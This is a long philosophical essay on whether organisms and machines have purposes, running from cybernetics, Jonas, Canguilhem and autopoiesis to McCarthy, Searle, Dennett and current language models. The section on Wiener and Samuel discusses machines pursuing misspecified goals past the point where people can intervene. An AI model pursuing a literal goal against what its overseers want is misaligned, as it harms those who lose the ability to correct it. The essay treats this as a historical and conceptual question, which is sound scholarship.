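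His answer, as Nahas reconstructs it, is that the man's purpose is more than the feedback between his senses and his actions. The man keeps to the course as a means to something else, such as delivering a cargo. If he is only following orders, he is working as a robot would, and we have to ask what his commander wants. We can stop asking only when we reach what Jonas called "ultimate concerns", the ends that people live by.

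People under orders still have purposes of their own. A sailor told to keep the ship on course means to do so, and he has reasons to obey, such as his wages or the fear of a court martial. An automatic pilot has no such reasons. The sailor therefore differs from the automatic pilot in having something to gain or lose, not in how he steers.

### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas's main objection was that cyberneticists confuse serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships. It could still have a purpose of its own, just as a guide dog serves its owner but also has its own goals, such as getting food. To show that the torpedo has no purpose of its own, Jonas needed an account of what having a purpose requires.

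The 1943 paper compared a patient whose hand swings past a glass of water with a machine that overcorrects. Jonas said that the patient's miss counts as a failure because he wants to drink. An engineer can reply that the machine fails too, because it misses the target it was set to reach. But the patient goes thirsty when he fails, while a large error is no worse for the machine than a small one.

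Jonas also accused the cyberneticists of explaining the behaviour, purposes and thinking of everyone and everything except themselves. This is mostly unfair. McCulloch's account of the human brain presumably applied to his own, and a theory does not refute itself by applying to the person who proposes it. To show a contradiction, Jonas would need to show that nobody can have good reasons for a belief that a feedback process produced, and he gave no adequate argument for that. He did have a point about how the cyberneticists talked. Wiener surely did not think that he was merely reporting an error signal when he pleaded for the human use of human beings.

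### Why organisms have to keep going

Jonas's own account starts from metabolism. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or idle, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps going, because it must keep replacing the matter it loses. An engine also takes in fuel, but the fuel passes through it, while food becomes part of the animal that eats it. An organism therefore stays the same individual by not staying the same matter, as Jonas put it in a later book quoted in *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002). Jonas thought an organism has needs because what it does now affects whether it will exist later.

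Some organisms do not need continuous metabolism to survive. Clinics store human embryos for years in liquid nitrogen, where their chemistry almost stops, and some later become children. Jonas could say that a frozen embryo is only potentially alive, but an engineer could say much the same of a thermostat still in its box, which is only potentially regulating temperature.

A candle flame exists only while it burns, its matter is always changing, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it, yet it does not seem to need anything. Wimsatt made a similar point about chemistry in *Function, Organization, and Selection*. When simple chemicals that speed up their own formation compete for the same ingredient, their populations can cycle and go extinct as animal populations do. He concluded that showing how a flow of energy sustains a structure does not by itself explain how its parts come to be adapted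 to one another and to their surroundings. He thought that explanation also requires natural selection.

Jonas could exclude the flame because he held that an organism depends on renewal and also has an urge to continue. But an urge to continue is already a purpose. If metabolism is supposed to explain why organisms have purposes, the urge cannot be part of the explanation.

Self-sacrifice is a further difficulty for the view that every purpose comes from an organism's need to preserve itself. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. On that view, these acts would be blunders. Jonas denied that the point of life was to last as long as possible, and remarked that life would never have begun if it were. He thought the question was what kind of existence is being prolonged. His view allows for the bee's sacrifice, but does not explain why metabolism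 should give a bee the purpose of defending a hive. Natural selection explains this better, because a worker bee dies to protect its relatives.

Jonas thought we know about striving from our own case. He wrote that "life can be known only by life", and he believed that an observer without a body could follow every reaction in a cell and miss that the cell was striving for anything. My hunger is good evidence that I want food, but it is much weaker evidence about a bacterium, which has a metabolism as I do but no nervous system. Jonas was relying on an analogy, as the cyberneticists were when they compared a torpedo with a cat. He needed to explain why a shared metabolism is a better guide to purpose than shared behaviour.

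### Norms and growth

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who also trained in medicine, approached the subject through illness. In his 1943 thesis on the normal and the pathological, he rejected the view that being ill means differing from the average. He thought medicine exists because people first feel sick. An ill person still lives by norms, but tolerates less change in their surroundings. Someone with one kidney, for instance, may live much as other people do until that kidney is injured. For Canguilhem, health includes being able to adopt new norms when circumstances change.

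On this view, the man with the tremor differs from the faulty servomechanism in what he does next. He may hold the glass with both hands, drink through a straw or ask somebody for help. He is learning another way to live with the condition, while the machine goes on overcorrecting. (Not everyone who is ill feels ill, of course. High blood pressure can do damage for years before anyone notices.)

Canguilhem denied that a machine can be ill in this sense. In a 1947 lecture called "Machine and Organism", he also reversed the usual comparison of organisms to machines. He argued that tools extend the body, so a biologist who explains an organ as a machine is explaining it by something people made to serve as an extra organ. He said that a machine has more purpose than an organism, because a machine's purpose is single and rigid. Organisms improvise, and one organ can sometimes take over another's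 work.

The rigidity Canguilhem described belonged to the machines he knew, not to machines in general. The same computer can be used to type letters and to play chess. After Ashby tied two of his homeostat's magnets together, it found new connections that kept the magnets within their limits. But it never changed the limits themselves, so it didn't produce the new norms Canguilhem was asking for.

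Gilbert Simondon, one of Canguilhem's students, knew cybernetics better than most French philosophers did, and invited Wiener to speak at a conference on information. He thought that a good analogy compares relations between things that remain different, and that the cyberneticists had gone from comparing organisms with servomechanisms to treating them as the same.

Simondon contrasted organisms with crystals. A seed crystal in a supersaturated solution grows at its surface until the solution is no longer supersaturated. An organism also draws on its surroundings, but it preserves its capacity for further change and reorganises itself from within. Ashby had compared the limits within which an organism can survive to the ranges within which the dials on a ship must stay. Simondon answered such comparisons by arguing that stability is a means for an organism, not its end. For example, a caterpillar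 has to keep its body fluids within certain limits, but it also turns into a butterfly.

Simondon went too far when he described a system in stable equilibrium as dead, with no potential left for change. A heated room in winter is not at equilibrium with the weather, because the thermostat and furnace keep it warm by continually using fuel. His observation about growth is better, since a thermostat will never turn into another kind of regulator unless somebody rebuilds it.

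### Purpose as a program

Meanwhile, some biologists were pointing to machines to justify talk of purpose. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems. He wanted to say that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs without implying that the future eggs cause the journey, and he credited engineers with making such language acceptable by building end-seeking automata. Pittendrigh claimed to have coined the term, but Hennig notes that someone had used it in a very similar way about twenty years earlier. According to Nahas, the psychologist Floyd Allport used "teleonomy" in 1937 to describe trends in a person's behaviour without supposing that an inner trait caused them.

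Pittendrigh thought that anything organised is organised with respect to some goal, and he applied this to armies and tidy rooms as well as to animals. But a room's tidiness serves the person who lives in it. If an animal's organisation has a purpose in the same way, we still have to explain whose purpose it is, and it can't be natural selection's, because natural selection is not a person and has no goals. In 1993 Pittendrigh called the genome a program and "Darwin's Demon" its programmer, but this metaphor only illustrates the problem and does not solve it.

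Ernst Mayr argued that the source of an animal's purpose is inside the animal. In his essay "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961, circulated on the mailing list Darwin-L in 1993), he wrote that an individual's purposive action, insofar as it depends on the individual's genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than that of a suitably programmed computer. He later contrasted such action with the fall of a rock, which reaches an end point only because of outside forces. Mayr agreed with the critics of the 1943 paper that the naval officer, not the torpedo, chooses the torpedo's target, but he thought that an animal's goals are set by its own genetic program.

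Nahas raises a good objection by asking what it would mean for the program to go wrong. A certain mutation makes fruit flies grow legs where their antennae should be. If a fly's goal is whatever its genes specify, the mutant has reached it perfectly. Calling the legs a defect requires some other standard. Mayr could have found one in the history of selection, which favoured flies with antennae. But he insisted on separating how a program works from how it originated, and he denied that natural selection sets future goals. Jonas can explain more easily why the legs are a defect, since a fly without antennae is worse at finding food.

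### Living things as self-producing machines

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to define life without appealing to purposes or programs. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, they called living things self-producing, or "autopoietic", machines. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network running and mark it off as a unit in space. In a cell, the metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs. A car is not autopoietic because its running does not produce car parts.

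Maturana and Varela described such a machine as homeostatic, with its own organisation as the variable it holds constant, but they did not conclude that it has a purpose. They said that people mention a machine's purpose because this helps a listener picture the machine, but that the purpose is not part of the machine's organisation. They thought the same was true of organisms. Nahas concludes that even if organisms are organised in a fundamentally different way from artefacts, this does not show that they have purposes. Jonas therefore has to argue separately that something that renews itself has needs.

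Varela later took that step himself. In an article published the year after he died, he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism, by producing itself, already has the purpose of maintaining its identity. It also gives its surroundings meaning, so sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going. They thought this was why Jonas had resisted the language of regulation. A biochemist can describe the membrane and the metabolism entirely from outside, but they thought this description omits the perspective that self-production creates.

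Bacteria provide some support for the idea that living things have needs of their own, though not for the idea that they have a point of view. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals that it can barely use. This is a mistake by a standard that no engineer chose, because the chemicals will not keep the bacterium alive. A missile that follows a flare makes a mistake only by the standard of the person who fired it.

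Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward pressed this objection in *Living systems*, asking why the language of purpose should suit living things when it is out of place in most of nature. In *Lived experience and cognitive science*, they criticised Jonas for crediting every organism with concern and desire, which they considered problematic anthropomorphism. A published reply, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, argued that Varela's approach does try to justify its claims about purpose scientifically, and that it pays too little attention to human experience rather than too much. The reply fairly describes what Varela was attempting, but the scientific part of his case establishes only that a cell produces itself. Villalobos and Ward could accept that without accepting that the cell cares about anything.

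Heras-Escribano, López-Silva and Lobo (2025) argue in *Lived experience and the naturalization of bodily experience* that ecological psychology, which studies how animals perceive opportunities for action, is well placed to make sense of bodily experience. This approach may help us understand creatures that have such experience, but it does not establish whether a bacterium has it.

### Survival as a regulated variable

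A cyberneticist can accept what Jonas says about metabolism and still treat survival as one more thing that feedback regulates. Maturana and Varela's description of organisms as homeostatic machines comes close to this, and Ashby had already defined his essential variables by their importance for survival. On this view, hunger is an error signal like any other, except that the animal dies if the corrections fail for long enough.

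A small model shows what the word "regulated" has to mean for this to work. Suppose a self-producing network has M units of machinery, and a fifth of it wears out each day. Each unit can make 0.4 new units a day, but only enough raw material arrives for 20. The daily change in M is therefore

−0.2M + (0.4M or 20, whichever is smaller)

With 100 units, the network loses 20 and makes 20 each day, so it stays the same size. If an accident destroys half of it, the network loses 10 of the remaining 50 units and makes 20. It grows to 60 the next day, then to 68, and eventually gets back to about 100.

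The network renews its parts and recovers from injury, but it has no reference value and no sensor. If the supply falls to 10 units a day, the network shrinks towards 50 and does nothing to find more material, even though it depends on its supplies. It returns to 100 only as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. A system can therefore maintain itself without feedback control. The reverse is also possible, since a thermostat acts on its error but does not depend on the result.

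A hungry animal registers that it is short of food, looks for some, and dies if it finds none for long enough. Its survival is a regulated variable in the strict sense, which requires more than self-production. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, include adaptive interaction and the instability of living systems among the crucial issues for theories of this kind, and argue that autopoiesis is mostly compatible with them.

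Jonas would say that the reply overlooks how an animal's survival depends on what it regulates, while a thermostat's does not. A manufacturer can connect a thermostat to a room, an oven or a fish tank, and the device will last equally well in all three. An animal that stops regulating the conditions it needs to survive soon dies. This difference is real, but it shows that failure matters to the animal, rather than merely killing it, only if one accepts Jonas's argument from experience.

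### Machines that would perish if they stopped

If what counts is that a thing's existence depends on its own activity, perhaps an engineer could build a machine that meets the condition. Walter's tortoises do not meet it, because a tortoise with a flat battery stays intact and its owner can recharge it. But a refrigerator held together by ice that it freezes itself would fall to pieces if it stopped for an hour on a warm day. Its existence would depend on what it does, yet most people would hesitate to say that it had a need. It would regulate its temperature just as an ordinary refrigerator does, and would differ only in what happens when it fails.

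Maturana and Varela would exclude the icy refrigerator because it does not make its own compressor. They held that any autopoietic physical system, meaning one that makes all its own parts, is alive even if people built it, and they complained that those who dislike this conclusion keep inventing further requirements for life. An artificial system of this kind therefore could not be a counterexample to the claim that only living things have needs, because it would count as living. With life defined this way, the claim does not settle whether a thing with needs must be born or can be built.

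In "Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines" (2021), the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin argued that people who contrast organisms with machines usually have old machines in mind, and that new work in robotics and bioengineering has made sharp lines between the evolved and the designed untenable. They and their colleagues had already used computer-generated designs to build tiny moving "xenobots" from frog cells. People designed and assembled xenobots, so they are artefacts, but their cells metabolise as a frog's do.

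The xenobot example is a good argument against contrasting organisms with artefacts, but not against Jonas's distinction. He could reply that a xenobot has needs because its cells are alive, and that a torpedo has none. The example is a bigger problem for Canguilhem and Simondon, who relied partly on what the machines of their time could not do.

Nahas defends a version of the old contrast. An artefact gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, so he thinks an account of purpose modelled on artefacts can never explain the purposes that belong to an organism itself. On his account, an organism is an agent because it pursues a way of life, in which many activities fit together over its whole life cycle, and not merely because it maintains itself. This makes better sense of the salmon, since spawning and dying are part of its way of life. He acknowledges that the theory he builds on may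 leave unclear which systems it applies to. The idea of a way of life does not remove this problem, since a generous observer might find one in an elaborate robot.

His argument about artefacts is also weaker than it seems. An artefact by definition has a purpose that people gave it, but the definition does not rule out other purposes. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and the dogs still have needs unrelated to farming.

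## The dispute over goals in artificial intelligence

Wiener argued in a December 1959 lecture that a machine can do harm by pursuing a goal whether or not it has needs of its own. The journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His main example of a learning machine was Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September.

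### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. Even though the factory works exactly as programmed, the owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

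This can happen only if the owner gives the factory a goal that differs from what he wants and finds out too late to stop it. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He explained the second fault by applying his theory of feedback to the person in charge. Like the patient with tabes dorsalis, who has strong muscles but cannot feel where his legs are, an owner can have a working off switch but lack the information that would make him use it. Suppose the factory makes 2,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, and the owner can afford 100,000 unsold ones. He has 50 days to notice. If he installs machinery that overproduces by 20,000 a day, he has only five days, so he has to check his stock ten times as often, even though the switch works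 as well as before.

Wiener also cited stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer as compensation for the son's death in the factory's machinery. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to train on war games, since enough real war to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country wants, the machine might choose a strategy that wins under those rules but destroys the country.

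Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He wrote that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can be completely both. This comparison was weaker because an enslaved philosopher in Rome had wants of his own before anybody gave him an order, while the bottle factory has none. It also made it easy for readers to think that Wiener was predicting rebellious machines, though his argument about the factory does not depend on rebellion.

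### What Samuel denied

Samuel answered the prediction of rebellion in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what has been put into it, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

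The two men disagreed less about whether machines have wills than this suggests. In a 1952 passage that Samuel (1981) quotes in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Wiener said that the danger of machines did not lie in any independent will or purpose, but was the danger of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory fits that description well, and Wiener did not claim in 1960 that the factory had a will either.

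They did disagree about whether the programmer's intentions make a machine safe. The factory owner specified as many bottles as possible, but he wanted to make money. If "the intentions of the programmer" means what he specified, Samuel was right that the factory has no intentions but the programmer's, but that does not protect the owner. If it means what the programmer wanted, Samuel was wrong about the factory, and he could not attribute its behavior to a malfunction. Subsidiary intentions make the problem worse, because a machine may correctly derive from its instructions a step that its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

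They also disagreed about originality. Wiener said that a checkers program able to beat its maker had escaped the maker's completely effective control. Samuel could say that he had written every rule by which the program changed its weights. Both descriptions are true. Someone who writes a program to find the thousandth prime number has in a sense put the answer, 7,919, into the machine, but may not know it until the machine prints it. The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in therefore depends on whether writing the rules counts as putting in their results. For Wiener's purposes it does not, because writing the rules is not enough to let someone guard against their results.

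Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that the human will is an illusion probably didn't worry Wiener, who had treated a bomber pilot as part of a servomechanism. Many philosophers also hold that people have wills even if everything they do has a physical cause. On that view, someone could think a future machine had a will without believing in magic. Samuel could still be right that no machine had one in 1960.

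Two decades later Samuel called Wiener's fear of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had shown it was largely unjustified. He added, fairly, that in 1952 Wiener had badly underestimated what computers would be able to do. But Samuel was judging how things had turned out by 1981, and that judgment doesn't answer the argument about the bottle factory.

### Test, operate, test, exit

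Also in 1960, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* that a feedback loop should replace the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. They called the loop a TOTE, for test-operate-test-exit, and illustrated it with a carpenter hammering a nail. He tests whether the nail sticks up. If it does, he hits it and tests again. When the nail is flush with the wood, he stops.

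Suppose a carpenter is hammering in a nail that stands 12 millimetres above the wood, and each blow drives it up to 5 millimetres. He checks its height before the first blow and after each one, finds 12, 7, 2 and 0, and stops after three blows. In harder wood, where a blow drives the nail only 3 millimetres, he finds 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0, and stops after four. A carpenter who had only learned to hit nails three times would leave this one sticking up. So far, the example matches the 1943 account of negative feedback.

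Miller and his colleagues also allowed loops to contain other loops. Hitting the nail consists of two smaller loops, one that lifts the hammer until it is up and another that brings it down until it strikes. Hammering might in turn be one step in building a shed. They called such a hierarchy a plan and compared it to a computer program. They defined an intention as the unfinished part of a plan that a person has started to carry out. On this account, to say that a man on his third hammer blow intends to finish the shed is to say that he has started a plan to build it and still has much of that plan to carry out.

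The hierarchy solves a problem that a single loop cannot. If the nail has hit a steel plate, it will never pass the test, and a carpenter with only one loop would keep hammering. A real carpenter gives up and gets a screw, because the nail was only a means of holding the boards together. One can add a higher loop that tests the boards, and a still higher one that tests the shed. But this leaves open why he wants a shed, which is similar to the question Jonas raised about the helmsman. Miller and his colleagues kept values separate from plans and did not claim that the TOTE explained values.

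### What Newell thought cybernetics had settled

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the proposal, which Mitchell quotes in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the organisers hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for people and improve themselves. They did not list giving machines purposes as an aim. A likely reason is the view, found in an essay by Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, that cybernetics had already dealt with the matter.

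Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the disputes that had divided the field and gave start and end dates for each. He dated "mechanism versus teleology" from 1640 to 1945 and marked it as settled with cybernetics. He wrote that if one wanted a particular event, it was the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. In his view, AI had since supplied many more examples of machines with purposes, but no new kind of argument.

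Newell's dates describe what AI researchers took for granted. Philosophers had not settled the question, since Taylor and Jonas published their objections after 1945, and Newell himself said it was still disputed outside AI. He also warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history. Still, he had a good reason for thinking AI needs the concept. A system can show intelligence only by accomplishing tasks, so anyone building an intelligent machine has to give it something to accomplish. But this is also true of the checkers program, and Samuel accepted it while denying that the program had any intentions of its own.

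Newell thought that the doubters kept changing their objection. In the 1940s they said that machines could not have purposes, and in the 1950s that they could not be intelligent. In the 1960s they sometimes said that machines could solve problems but never really learn, even though Samuel's program had already learned to beat him. Newell thought the same worry lay behind all three claims. But if a machine does something that people had thought required a mind, and does it by a method that plainly requires none, the doubters can reasonably conclude that they had picked the wrong test.

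According to Newell, AI separated from cybernetics between about 1955 and 1965 over several issues at once. Cyberneticists described systems by continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, and took ideas from the nervous system. AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and took ideas from psychology. AI researchers also worked on puzzles, proofs and games, while those who stayed closer to cybernetics worked on pattern recognition and learning. By 1971 the separation was so complete that the organisers of the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

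AI researchers kept the cybernetic idea of comparing a present state with a goal. In the late 1950s, Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that listed the differences between its present state and its goal and looked for an operation that would reduce one of them. They illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. He needs a battery, which he can get at a garage. Getting to the garage is a subsidiary intention of the kind Samuel described.

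Artificial intelligence researchers dropped the continual return of signals from outside. The carpenter tests a real nail, and a torpedo follows the sound of a real ship. A program looking for a proof compares one stored expression with another, and nothing outside can disturb it while it works. It still has a goal in the sense of a reference value, and an error still guides its next step. But moving the ship and watching the torpedo respond was a way to test the torpedo's goal, and that test no longer applies in any obvious way. To find out the program's goal, one has to read the program or know what its symbols stand for. Philosophers next asked whether the symbols stand for anything to the program itself, and they argued about this using a much simpler machine.

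### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth meeting, thought it was proper to describe even a thermostat in mental terms. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke. His thermostat turns the heat off one degree above its setting and on one degree below. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and said it does not understand "too cold" because those words belong to our language.

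McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for a computer program, because even an engineer with the full listing often cannot see what state the program is in, and simulating it may take far too long. Saying "it thinks the flight is full" may be enough to find the fault.

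He gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. The example shows that the vocabulary of belief can distinguish a bad reading from a failed action, though a plumber could make the same distinction equally well by saying that the sensor works and the valve is stuck.

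McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as new information arrives, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, one should also ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour, which is why a stone gets none. He compared the method to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up for a reasonably long message. This assurance is weaker for a thermostat, because three beliefs and one goal are like a very short message, which can have more than one solution.

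John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He asked readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, a lump of metal on the wall, to have beliefs in the sense that their husbands, wives and children do. People hold beliefs firmly or hesitantly, and can be dogmatic or superstitious about them. Searle thought that any science of the mind must start from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that does not distinguish between them has failed. He argued that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools extend our purposes, and so we naturally speak as though the purposes were theirs.

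Part of Searle's objection only appeals to what everyone thinks, and McCarthy was proposing that everyone think a little differently. A newborn baby's beliefs, if it has any, are probably not dogmatic either. But Searle's examples are a stronger objection when judged by McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy. If I learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, I can infer that she may put on a jumper, that she will say so if asked, and that she will change her mind if she learns that the thermometer is broken. From the thermostat's belief I can infer only that the furnace will come on. The two ascriptions convey some of the same information, but far from all of it. By that standard, it would be better to call the ascription to the thermostat partly legitimate. McCarthy allows for this when he says that one should ascribe mental qualities separately, rather than only to something with a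 whole mind.

Searle allowed that machines could have goals. He held that brains are machines of a kind, and that anything with the same causal powers as a brain would also have a mind. But he did not say what those powers are, so his view cannot be used to check whether a given device has them.

### The torpedo from three points of view

Daniel Dennett, who had been writing on the subject since 1971, asked instead what people gain by talking about beliefs and goals. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, or from its design, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. One can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess computer this way because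 they cannot follow its calculations. Dennett held that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

This does not give goals to everything. We can predict that a lectern will stay put without saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best possible place. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case of a thing with beliefs, but he pointed out that the same device could be connected to a boiler or a fish tank without registering the difference, so there is little reason to say that its belief is about rooms. As engineers added eyes, a fuel gauge and some knowledge of the house, the device would suit fewer other situations, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about that house. Dennett saw no point in this series where real belief suddenly begins.

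These views give three verdicts on the homing torpedo of 1943:

| | Does it have a goal? | What is the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Yes, legitimately | That the noise should be dead ahead |
| Searle | Only in a manner of speaking | The navy's, to sink a ship |
| Dennett | Yes, in a minimal way | Whatever best predicts its course |

None of the three men discussed this torpedo in the works described here, so this paragraph applies what they said about other devices. McCarthy's rule of economy favours saying that the torpedo wants the noise rather than the ship, because we can explain everything it does without mentioning ships. Dennett's method leads to much the same conclusion. If the torpedo wanted to hit a ship, we would expect it to ignore a noisy decoy after passing it a few times, but it will keep circling. The hypothesis that it wants to keep the noise ahead of it predicts the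 circling correctly. But an engineer who knows the design gains almost nothing from either hypothesis, so the torpedo is near the lectern's end of Dennett's range.

Rosenblueth and colleagues, who called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", would have agreed most with Dennett. Like them, he looked for goals in a thing's behaviour rather than in what it is made of. But his test was stricter, because it considered what a system would do in a wide range of circumstances and whether a simpler description would predict its behaviour equally well. His account is therefore less open to Taylor's objection about the forest fire. Searle's objection still applies, because whether something is worth describing as having goals seems to depend on who is describing it. Dennett replied that the patterns in behaviour are real. He argued that a Martian who could predict the movement of every particle in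 a stock exchange, but had no notion of buying or selling, would miss something true about it.

### Language models and their instructions

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, suit the intentional stance much better than a thermostat does. Their behaviour is far more varied, and even the engineers who train them usually cannot predict an answer from the internal workings. Philosophers now tend to call the general view behind this stance interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

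The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), thinks that a language model would plausibly have desires if interpretationism were true, that is, if being interpretable as having desires were enough to have them. Someone working through a puzzle with a model, for example, would naturally interpret the model as wanting to help solve it. But he adds that most philosophers do not think interpretability is enough. A common reason is a thought experiment from 1981, in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. The machine would be as easy to interpret as a person, yet hardly anyone thinks it would want anything. Language models differ from this machine because they answer questions nobody has asked before, so the example counts against interpretationism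 without settling whether language models have desires.

Even an interpretationist has to establish which desires explain the behaviour. If one user asks a model to argue for higher taxes and another asks it to argue against them, it will usually oblige both. A desire to do what the user asks explains this more sensibly than a desire about taxes that reverses between conversations. But that desire would explain very little if the model did as it was told when a request came in one wording and something quite different when it came in another. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider whether models' outputs are stable enough to explain as attempts to promote goals, and conclude that the evidence is not decisive. They are more confident that the models have internal representations of the world.

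The case looks stronger for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act over time. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the agents that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023 to inhabit a small simulated town. Each had a written memory of what had happened to it, which the program searched when deciding what the agent should do next. One agent spent a day organising a Valentine's Day party, inviting others and working their suggestions into the plans. Little besides the goal of holding a party unifies those separate conversations. That is a good argument from the intentional stance, and a thermostat could not provide this sort of evidence.

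Still, the researchers had written the wish to hold a party into the agent's description before the simulation began. This fits Samuel's account, in which a human specifies an intention in advance and the program derives subsidiary ones from it. An interpretationist can reply that the agent had the goal wherever it came from, just as a secretary who organises a party at her employer's request intends to hold it. But the secretary could refuse, and she has other purposes that the request may conflict with. It is hard to say what reason the agent would have had to refuse such a request if the researchers had left the wish out of its description.

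### Looking for the goal inside

If behaviour does not settle what a system's goal is, one can look inside the system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes explaining what a system does by finding its attitudes to particular propositions, such as a belief that it is hot outside or a desire that it be cooler. He would like researchers to be able to log these attitudes as the system works. This would be like finding the dial on the thermostat. It would also answer Scheffler's difficulty about the dog at the mouth of the cave, since one would no longer have to infer its goal from what it would do if the door opened.

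*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* casts doubt on the obvious method of finding desires in an AI system, which is to write down what a desire normally does and look for an internal state that does the same. Researchers usually identify such states with special tools under artificial conditions, and a state that functions as a desire under those conditions may not do so in ordinary use. They then have to check the system's behaviour. A thermostat avoids this problem because it has one dial, and anyone can turn it and watch the furnace.

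*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if this is right, it does not settle whether a model has goals, because the argument concerns only the intentions that give words meaning. One can ask whether a chess program is trying to win, for example, even though it does not mean anything by its moves.

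Showing that a model's words have meaning also would not show that the model acts intentionally. Some philosophers hold that the words do have meaning, because producing them depends on a mapping between the model's internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that it leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where food is, but we need not suppose that the bee intends to tell the others. The overview finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people sometimes attribute to them.

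Like Jonas, the neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from the living body. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because brains first developed to keep bodies within the limits of survival. He calls this position biological naturalism, a name Searle also used for his own view. Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, which he treats as a matter of what a system can do. His view therefore gives a reason to doubt that a machine would *feel* anything when it failed, but no particular reason to doubt that it was pursuing a goal, though people sometimes cite his view to deny that machines have goals.

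### Goals that come from training

Patrick Butlin asks how a system came to behave as it does, rather than looking at its present behaviour or its body. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts two ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, the machine receives examples with the right answers and adjusts itself to match them. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards, and comes to do more of what leads to them. Engineers call only reinforcement learning systems agents, and Butlin thinks they are right.

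His reason is that in reinforcement learning an action can be valuable because of what it makes possible later. In a game with two moves, for example, opening with A might earn 1 point and lead to a position where there is nothing more to win, while opening with B earns nothing but leads to a position worth 5. A reinforcement learner that tries both will find that B leads to the higher total and settle on it. A supervised learner will also play B if its teacher has marked B as correct, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by watching them play.

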